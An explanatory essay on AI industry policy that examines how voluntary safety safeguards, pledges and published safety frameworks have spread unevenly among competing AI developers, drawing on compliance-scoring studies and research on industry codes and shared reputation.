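# Why voluntary safety features spread unevenly across competing AI developers

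## What is a voluntary safeguard, and what have AI developers promised?

AI developers add many protections that no law requires, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. Independent specialists try to make the model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the company then fixes what it can. Some developers do this and others do not, sometimes even after promising to. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to tests of this kind. Computer Weekly, citing Politico, reported in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps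 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A voluntary safeguard is a protection, such as outside testing, that a company adds to its product or practice although no law requires it. Whether a safeguard is voluntary depends on place and date, because a legislature can make it mandatory, as California and the European Union have begun to do. A misuse protection is a safeguard meant to stop people from using an AI model to do deliberate harm, such as fraud, hacking or making a weapon. Other safeguards deal with accidents or bias, and some, including outside testing, serve several purposes. An industry code is a set of rules that competing companies agree to follow. Usually a trade association writes it or a government brokers it.

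A company can promise a protection, publish a policy about it, or actually run it, and companies sometimes do one without the others. For example, a safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. By December 2025, twenty companies had promised to publish one and twelve of them had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Readers cannot tell from a published framework whether the company runs the tests it describes or would hold back a model that failed them.

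### Kinds of safeguard

Most of the safeguards that matter for misuse fall into seven kinds.

- Refusal training: the developer trains the model on dangerous requests until it declines them. A user who words the request cleverly can sometimes still get an answer.
- Filters on inputs and outputs: separate software reads each request and each answer and blocks the ones that look dangerous. It also blocks some harmless ones, which annoys paying customers.
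- Account and identity checks: the developer asks who the user is, watches accounts for suspicious patterns and closes those that break its rules.
- Limited access to risky abilities: the developer keeps an ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software, from the general public and offers it only to users it has vetted.
- Marks on generated content: the developer hides a signal in an image or recording (a watermark), or attaches a label to the file, so that other people can tell that a machine made it.
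- Testing before release: staff or outsiders attack the model to find out what harm it can do. People in the field call this red-teaming.
- Security of model weights: the weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Developers guard them against hackers and against their own staff.

Several of these safeguards, such as filters and account checks, work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. A user with some skill can train the refusals away. Testing before release still works, and it matters more because the developer cannot take the model back. So a company that publishes its weights cannot copy all of its rivals' safeguards, even if it wants to.

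### How to tell whether safeguards converge

Safeguards converge when competitors' protections become more alike, and the opposite is divergence. Measuring either requires knowing how many competitors have the safeguard, how soon each got it, and how strong it is. Suppose five developers sell chatbots and all five now run a filter against requests for help with weapons. They have converged completely on the first measure. But if one installed its filter in 2023 and another only in 2026, anyone the early adopter turned away could try the late one for three years. And if the best filter stops 95 of 100 dangerous test requests while the weakest stops 40, the filters still differ greatly in strength.

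Convergence need not mean improvement. If the developer with the best filter weakened it to match the worst, to save money or to please customers, the five would become more alike and their users less safe. Some of these measures are also easier for an outsider to take than others. For safety frameworks, METR has counted how many companies have published one, and the timing is also clear. The earliest frameworks appeared in September 2023, and more than two years later eight of the twenty companies had still not published one. Strength is much harder to measure because it takes a close reading of each framework and some knowledge of what the company does in practice.

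### The pledges, 2023 to 2026

Joint pledges are the closest thing AI developers have to an industry code, and governments have requested most of them. On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks, including attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would develop ways to show users when content is AI-generated, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and prioritize research on social harms such as bias. The eighth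 commitment, which is hardly a safeguard, was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies left a good deal unspecified. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the signatories had promised to release weights "only when intended" without giving a rule for deciding when that would be, and had not explained how test results would affect release decisions. In the detailed text, the promise to label generated content covered sound and images but apparently not writing. The companies probably set no rule on weights because Meta was publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models while most of the others kept theirs private, and a joint text can contain only what every signatory will accept.

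The commitments were also narrow in scope. They applied to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and Ee and O'Brien noted that the full text defined these as "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, the commitments did not cover a new model that matched the leading models without surpassing them. This gap is awkward because the pledge's value depends on followers doing what the leaders do.

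Eight more companies accepted the same commitments on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledge as a "bridge to government action", so the companies signed knowing that rules might follow. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced that Apple had joined on 26 July 2024, a year after the original group, bringing the total to sixteen. That total slightly overstates how many competing AI developers signed, because some of the companies were mainly suppliers to developers, such as Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Scale AI, which mainly prepares training data.

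By then, developers had made a second, more exact pledge. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven original White House signatories, as well as Cohere and IBM. The newcomers were xAI, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu from China. The central promise, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

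The commitments run roughly as follows:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduces it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It describes the measures that will keep the risk below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights.
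4. It lays down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no measure can bring the risk back down, the company does not develop or release the model at all.
5. It keeps investing in its ability to do all of this.
6. It gives named roles and enough resources to the work.
7. It reports publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.
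8. It explains what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in checking its work, "if at all".

This pledge asks more of a company than the 2023 one did, because it sets a deadline and calls for a public document, which allowed METR to count who had delivered. It does much less to ensure that the safeguards are strong. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", so two signatories could both keep the pledge and stop at very different levels of danger. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. Under the eighth commitment, it seems a company could comply by explaining that no outsider checks its work.

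MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025, days before the Paris summit. This brought the number of signatories to twenty.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for government review of frontier models, and in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to it at the White House. The administration does not plan to publish the text, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company does what it agreed to do.

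The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI) followed on 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This time much of the push came from inside the industry. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, traced the idea to a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then sent round a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch where the executives agreed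 the text, but neither company signed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies already took some of the steps in some form or had promised them before, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A signature is therefore weak evidence that the accord changed anything, since it may only record an existing practice. The accord also drew no newcomers to voluntary commitments. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both, did not sign the new accord, and no company from outside the United States took part.

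The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is also the vaguest. King Charles III presented the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after two months of negotiation. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that the companies helped to develop the guidelines, which are not meant as a system of regulation. One principle is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise that general.

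### Why a signature may not be enough

None of the published pledges sets a penalty for a company that falls short. Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Four ideas from research on industry codes help to explain when competitors police each other and when they do not. Shared reputation is the public's habit of judging a whole industry by the conduct of any one member, which gives careful companies a reason to care what careless ones do. Free-riding is enjoying a benefit that others provide, such as an industry's good name, without contributing to it. Adverse selection happens when poor performers join a code to look like good ones. Symbolic adoption is accepting a code on paper without changing what the company does.

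## How unevenly have safeguards spread among AI developers?

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their 2023 commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an outside check based on what the sixteen signatories had published about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text. Three of them cover red-teaming, and ask whether the company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover all the risks that the commitments name, from biological weapons to bias. The researchers searched each company's own documents up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports, and gave a point where they found enough evidence that the company had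 done what the indicator described. This took more judgement than a yes-or-no count might suggest. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67% and IBM 53%, and no other company got above 50%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

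| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marks on AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research on social harms | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The figure at the top of the table is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no models for producing sound or images. Each of them gained four points out of 30, which matters for a company like Inflection, whose total was only 11. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains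 a standard for attaching labels to media files. A shared standard probably made this safeguard easier to adopt than the others.

The lowest figure, for weight security, also needs correcting. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 23% in another because they score Palantir at zero in their text and at 100% in a chart. The lower figure fits their statement that eleven companies scored zero. Some of the eleven largely do not develop models and may have few weights to guard, but Meta, which does develop models, also scored zero.

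The individual indicators show more clearly which safeguards spread. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. All sixteen had joined a forum on AI safety, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Seven companies showed that they red-team their own models and eight that they bring in outsiders to do so, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every risk on the list. Joining a forum and describing a model take little effort, while the steps that few companies documented require specialist staff or give outsiders access to internal information.

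### Early signers and Forum members

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The gap is wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six averaged 74%, the other ten companies averaged 41%, and every member scored higher than every non-member.

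The two patterns are hard to separate because all six Forum members were also among the first seven signers. The seventh, Inflection, stayed outside the Forum and scored 37%, below the average of the later group. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that signing early did not make much difference by itself. The later signers did not have an easier promise to keep. Wang and colleagues note that the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, a wider scope than the July text. Both groups signed more than fifteen months before the scoring.

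Part of the Forum's lead comes from an indicator that gave credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, which companies earned largely by being Forum members. But that indicator accounts for at most about three percentage points of the 34-point gap. I would guess that the gap has more to do with the kinds of companies in the Forum than with its activities. Its members build the most capable models and can afford staff to test and document them, while many nonmembers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell other software.

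### Grades from an expert panel

The White House study stops at the end of 2024 and includes no Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers nine developers from the United States, China and Europe. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from published material and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing.

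Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They graded against a fixed standard instead of ranking companies against each other, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, on a scale where 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), graded eight of the nine companies on the same scale.

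| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

The best overall score is only a C+. The companies differ most on governance and accountability, which covers a company's legal structure and its protection for staff who report problems. Anthropic got a B there and four companies failed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. No company failed on information sharing, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B- or better, while no other company got above a D+. On risk assessment, the same three companies got a C+, Meta got a D+, and four of the other five failed.

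Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers how developers prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including how they would keep control of it. The highest grade was a D+, and six companies failed. Some gaps in other domains were just as widespread. No company had run controlled trials with people to measure how much its flagship model helps them cause harm, and almost none had its safety tests reviewed by anyone truly independent. The leading companies test more and publish more about their tests, but they are barely ahead in letting outsiders check the results.

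The companies' scores moved further apart between the two editions. The top three barely changed, while the average of the five companies below them fell from 1.08 to 0.84. Not all of this reflects changes in conduct. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Answering the institute's survey also counts towards a company's grade and gives reviewers more information. Meta, the only company to gain, answered in 2026 but not in 2025. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its largest falls were in governance and information sharing, where grades depend heavily on what a company discloses. The survey does not explain every change, though. DeepSeek answered neither time and fell even further than xAI, and reviewers also credited Meta with more testing of its models.

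### What published safety frameworks have in common

In August 2024, three months after the Seoul pledge, METR found that three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks. All three had done so before signing. By March 2025, the month after the pledge's deadline, METR (2025) was also comparing the policies of Nvidia, Cohere, xAI and Magic. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks.

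Among the twenty signatories, the American ones were much more likely to have published a framework. All but IBM and Inflection had done so, nine of the eleven. Only three of the nine from other countries had: Cohere from Canada, Naver from South Korea and G42 from Abu Dhabi. Samsung, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had not. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline they had agreed to.

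METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contain, looking for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A way of revising the framework | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
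| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four. The companies agree more on elements that leave them free to decide what to do, such as having some oversight and revising the document from time to time, than on elements that could force a decision. The element at the bottom of the table, bringing out a model's full abilities during testing, matters because a model often shows them only after testers have worked hard, for example by giving it tools or removing its training to refuse. A company that tests lightly may never find that its model has crossed even a strict threshold.

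The frameworks also mostly agree on which dangers to look for. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory output. Ten name cyberattacks as a category, but only six cover AI that speeds up AI research, and two cover manipulation.

Two frameworks can include the same element and still differ in strength. METR counted thresholds as present in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. In the version METR compared, Anthropic's threshold for weapons was a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it. OpenAI set a similar line. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which seems to leave room to release a dangerous model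 if people could get the same help elsewhere. xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR's counts for halting are also out of date, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

### How far to trust these measures

There are good reasons to doubt all of these numbers, but two patterns seem solid to me. A few large developers, nearly all American, are well ahead of the rest in the safeguards that outsiders can see. Across the industry, safeguards that cost little or help sell the product have spread much further than those that would let an outsider check the company or would require it to stop.

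The most serious doubt about these scores is that Wang and colleagues gave a zero both to companies that had done nothing and to companies that had acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. How much this distorts a score depends on the safeguard. Companies have good reason to say little about how they guard their weights, because the details could help a thief, so the 17% score for weight security probably understates what they do. The Future of Life Institute did not grade spending on weight security because too little information was public.

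Rewards for reporting flaws, by contrast, work only if outsiders know about them. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment. For most of them, the most likely explanation is that they had no such scheme for their AI systems. Salesforce, for example, ran a reward programme but did not specify that it covered AI. The 34% for outside reporting is therefore better evidence of a real gap than the lower figure for weights.

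In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but much less on sharing information and on outside reporting. The companies had good reason to tell a journalist about their achievements, so these weak spots are unlikely to be due only to missing web pages.

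Yes-or-no scoring doesn't show how strong a safeguard is. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some of the abuse. A company that ran one modest test and a company that ran a hundred could both score a point for red-teaming. Scoring this way makes companies look more alike than they are, so it cannot easily explain the wide gaps between their scores, but it does make a high score weak evidence of good protection.

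The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy organisation, and its views show in the Index. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably reject that political position. The institute also chose the companies, the indicators and the reviewers. Six of the seven reviewers hold university posts, and the other leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Small differences in score, such as Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87, are not meaningful.

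Strict graders would lower everyone's marks, so the failing grades for existential safety may be due as much to the reviewers' standard as to the companies. Strict grading less easily explains why other people using other methods found the same leaders. Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta, though only those four companies appear in both studies. METR's comparison adds a little more support because the six Forum members, which took the top six places in the White House study, all have frameworks with at least eight of the nine elements.

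I would put less weight on the Chinese companies' low grades. The Index relies heavily on voluntary documents, which are common in the United States, while Chinese developers answer mainly to binding rules and official standards. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules so they could allow for this, but it is hard to know how well that worked.

None of these studies shows that signing a pledge made a company safer. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the early signers may already have been the more careful ones, as Wang and colleagues suspect. The frameworks allow a slightly better test. Of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, three already had a framework, and seven of the other thirteen had published one by December 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had none in June 2026. The pledge may have pushed some companies to act,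 but two non-signers are a very small comparison group, and laws requiring such documents were also approaching.

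## What does a company gain from a safeguard that no law requires?

A safeguard takes money and staff time and sometimes drives customers away, so a company that adds one without a legal duty usually expects something in return. Customers may prefer a product they trust, skilled people may prefer to work there, and a company that avoids accidents keeps more of its value. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* estimates that a listed company loses $14 million in market value for each injury, and between $465 million and $720 million when an incident kills people. A safeguard can also help in court. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) notes that even a company with a poor record can defend itself against a charge of wilful negligence if it followed the same practices as its competitors. That gives a company a reason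 to adopt a safeguard once most of its rivals have it.

Other gains go to the whole industry. Suppose one developer spends heavily to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and no attack happens. The public stays calm about AI and legislators feel less pressure to write strict rules, which benefits a rival that spent nothing as much as the developer that paid.

A safeguard that wins customers or recruits for the company that adopts it can spread without any agreement, because competitors that lose them have their own reason to copy it. Public trust in the industry is a much weaker incentive, since each company does best if the others pay for it. Most safeguards bring some of both gains, and the mix depends largely on what outsiders can see. Lenox argues that if activists and customers could measure each company's conduct, they would punish the worst and reward the best,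 and companies would improve on their own, with no need for an industry code.

### When outsiders cannot tell companies apart

Outsiders usually cannot measure each company's conduct well, so they judge the industry as a whole. Researchers call this shared reputation a reputation commons, like a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes two ways in which one company's failure hurts the rest. Competitors tend to use similar processes, so people can infer something about the others from an accident at one. It is also often easier to penalise a whole industry than to find the culprit. When the US government could not work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

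A rival's recall can cause large losses even for a company that did nothing wrong. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that a drug recall by one manufacturer lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1%. In the car industry, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

The public judges some industries as a group more than others. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, these are mostly industries that sell to other manufacturers, such as chemicals and wood pulp. People hear about the spills but do not notice the benefits, which reach them inside other companies' products. Patients, by contrast, feel the benefit of drugs. The drug industry had no plans for a code of this kind because its members saw no need for one, even though one study estimated that side effects kill more than 100,000 Americans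 a year.

AI developers' reputations are partly separate and partly shared. Many people use a chatbot under its brand name and can see what it does for them, which should help them tell companies apart. But the technology is new, and Barnett and King cite research by Slovic and Weber suggesting that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people more than a deadly one in a familiar system such as the railways. A serious misuse of one model could therefore hurt every developer.

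### What happened to chemical companies' share prices

Barnett and King tested the theory on the American chemical industry. On 3 December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers became wary of anything to do with chemicals, and managers at other chemical companies realised that a competitor's accident could hurt them. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that required members to tell local communities about the risks of their plants and to prepare for emergencies.

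The researchers followed 735 companies with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks, found 359 possible accidents, and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone and that they could date and trace to a company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they estimated how every other company's share price would normally have moved, given the movement of the whole market, and compared that with its actual movement over the next five days. An accident of average severity lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%. The table gives the average loss for other companies in the same branch of the industry.

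| Period | Rivals' loss after an average accident |
|---|---|
| 1980–1984, before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| 1985–1989, between Bhopal and the code | about 1.1% |
| 1990–2000, under the code | negligible |

Before the code, an accident at one company cost its rivals almost as much as it cost that company. Barnett and King found that once the code was in place, an accident at a member company did less damage to all other companies, including those that had not joined. Members were no better protected than non-members from the fallout of accidents elsewhere. After accounting for the reduced damage from members' accidents, the researchers found no further benefit distinguishable from chance. The code's benefit was therefore almost entirely shared by members and non-members, and Barnett and King could not fully explain why companies paid for it.

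The evidence is good but has gaps. The period before Bhopal supplies only 4% of the observations, so the 0.3% figure is based on few accidents. Investors might also have calmed down because Bhopal was fading from memory. Barnett and King checked for this and found no significant effect of time since the disaster, though in some versions of the analysis the check made the increase after Bhopal less certain. The drop in harm from members' accidents is better supported, because it remained when they controlled for whatever else was happening each year.

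The reason for the drop is less clear. Barnett and King think that members' openness reassured people, but they did not measure how much members told the public. They also cite earlier studies in which members cut pollution no faster than non-members. An industry with a shared reputation can therefore benefit from explaining itself well, whether or not its plants become safer.

### Why well-known companies have more to lose

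Campaigners who cannot tell good companies from bad ones often target a famous one. Barnett and King give the example of Nike and Starbucks, which faced protests over working conditions at their suppliers, although conditions at their rivals' suppliers were no better. A large company also gets more of any shared gain. If public trust in an industry rises, a company with a third of the sales gets roughly a third of the benefit, which may justify paying for a safeguard that smaller competitors benefit from for free. Nash adds that large companies can more easily afford the fixed cost of drawing up a code.

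In Barnett and King's data, larger companies lost a smaller share of their value after their own accidents, perhaps because they had better public relations or more lines of business. If the same holds for AI developers, Google, which also earns money from advertising and other businesses, could withstand a scandal better than a company that sells only AI.

Anthropic has made safety part of its public identity. When it filed to go public in October 2026, it listed damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks for investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst warned that an AI failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. A developer with a few thousand users and no reputation for safety risks much less.

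### Raising everyone or standing apart

A company that is safer than its rivals can try to improve the whole industry, or it can persuade outsiders to stop judging the industry as one. The second often benefits the company more, because it keeps the reward for itself. American textile makers tried this in 1992 with a voluntary environmental programme. About a third of the trade association's members took part, and Nash found that they tended to supply brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct. The programme was meant to win those buyers, and the other members could ignore it.

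A company needs proof of its safeguards to stand out from competitors. According to Barnett and King, a badge of quality works only if joining is too burdensome for poor performers but worthwhile for good ones, a credible outsider checks compliance, and buyers can reward or punish individual companies. A badge open to any company may even harm a careful one. Lenox describes "loners", companies that do well on their own and stay out of a code partly because some of its members have bad records.

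A developer that earns money from being safer than its rivals gains less if they catch up, so it has a commercial reason to advertise the difference and little reason to help them close it.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that a leading company can use the advantages it gains from a safeguard to push its competitors to adopt it too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives the fullest account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company first shows that a safeguard is workable and publishes the method, which makes it easier to copy. People who care about the safeguard then begin to choose that company. Amodei asks new recruits who joined because of some good practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have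 the same effect. Rivals then adopt the safeguard to avoid losing people and business, even if they don't care about safety, and nobody has to negotiate an agreement.

Amodei argues that the leading company can do the most to raise its competitors' standards. But a company can also use this argument to justify, on safety grounds, building more powerful AI as quickly as it can. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, which includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepts that leading also speeds up the field, and that competition can lower standards as well as raise them.

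Safety frameworks are the best case for the argument that voluntary safeguards improve a company's reputation. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by May 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since followed, and note that California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks for their laws. But governments were also pressing all the large developers for safety promises in the same months, and most of the eleven published only after the Seoul summit had set a deadline. A framework also takes fairly little work to write and is easy to revise.

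Filters against biological weapons have a more mixed record. Anthropic turned on stricter filters for its most capable models in May 2025. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some other companies had since installed similar ones. But Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's complaint that competitors sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. If he is right, rivals copied the filters but saw an advantage in making theirs looser.

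Anthropic's promise to pause did not persuade its rivals to do the same. Until February 2026, its framework implied that it would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. The company then dropped that language, arguing that if it paused alone it would fall behind less careful developers. It also moved its stricter standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly more effective and costs about the same. That pledge would help competition raise safety standards if other developers made it too.

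Amodei's other examples show how much a company can lose by adopting a safeguard first. In February 2026, Anthropic had its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Constantin, it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had better safeguards in place. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up much of a several-month lead. By October, Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at such attacks.

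The newest case is too recent to support firm conclusions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the state of the art for research on improving later ones. A few hours later, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic's lead, but it had already published new rules for managing its most capable models on 18 November, and Anthropic itself acknowledged that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training since the summer.

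Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz had read the company's share filing to mean that it would unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The 14-day wait goes a little further than that, but it still suggests that even a developer committed to leading by example limits what it does alone when the main drawback is losing ground to competitors.

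Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argues that one company's example has little effect on its rivals unless the companies trust and communicate with each other (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*). The cases above fit that view better for costly safeguards than for cheap ones.

### Do buyers reward safety?

The race to the top depends on someone preferring the safer company. Amodei's evidence on recruits comes from long experience of hiring, but it is one executive's account of a strategy he designed. The evidence on customers is thinner. Barnett and King note studies finding that quality certificates can work as a signal to business buyers, and the textile makers expected a similar reward. In both cases, companies are buying from other companies and have someone whose job is to check suppliers. A hospital or bank choosing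 an AI system may behave the same way.

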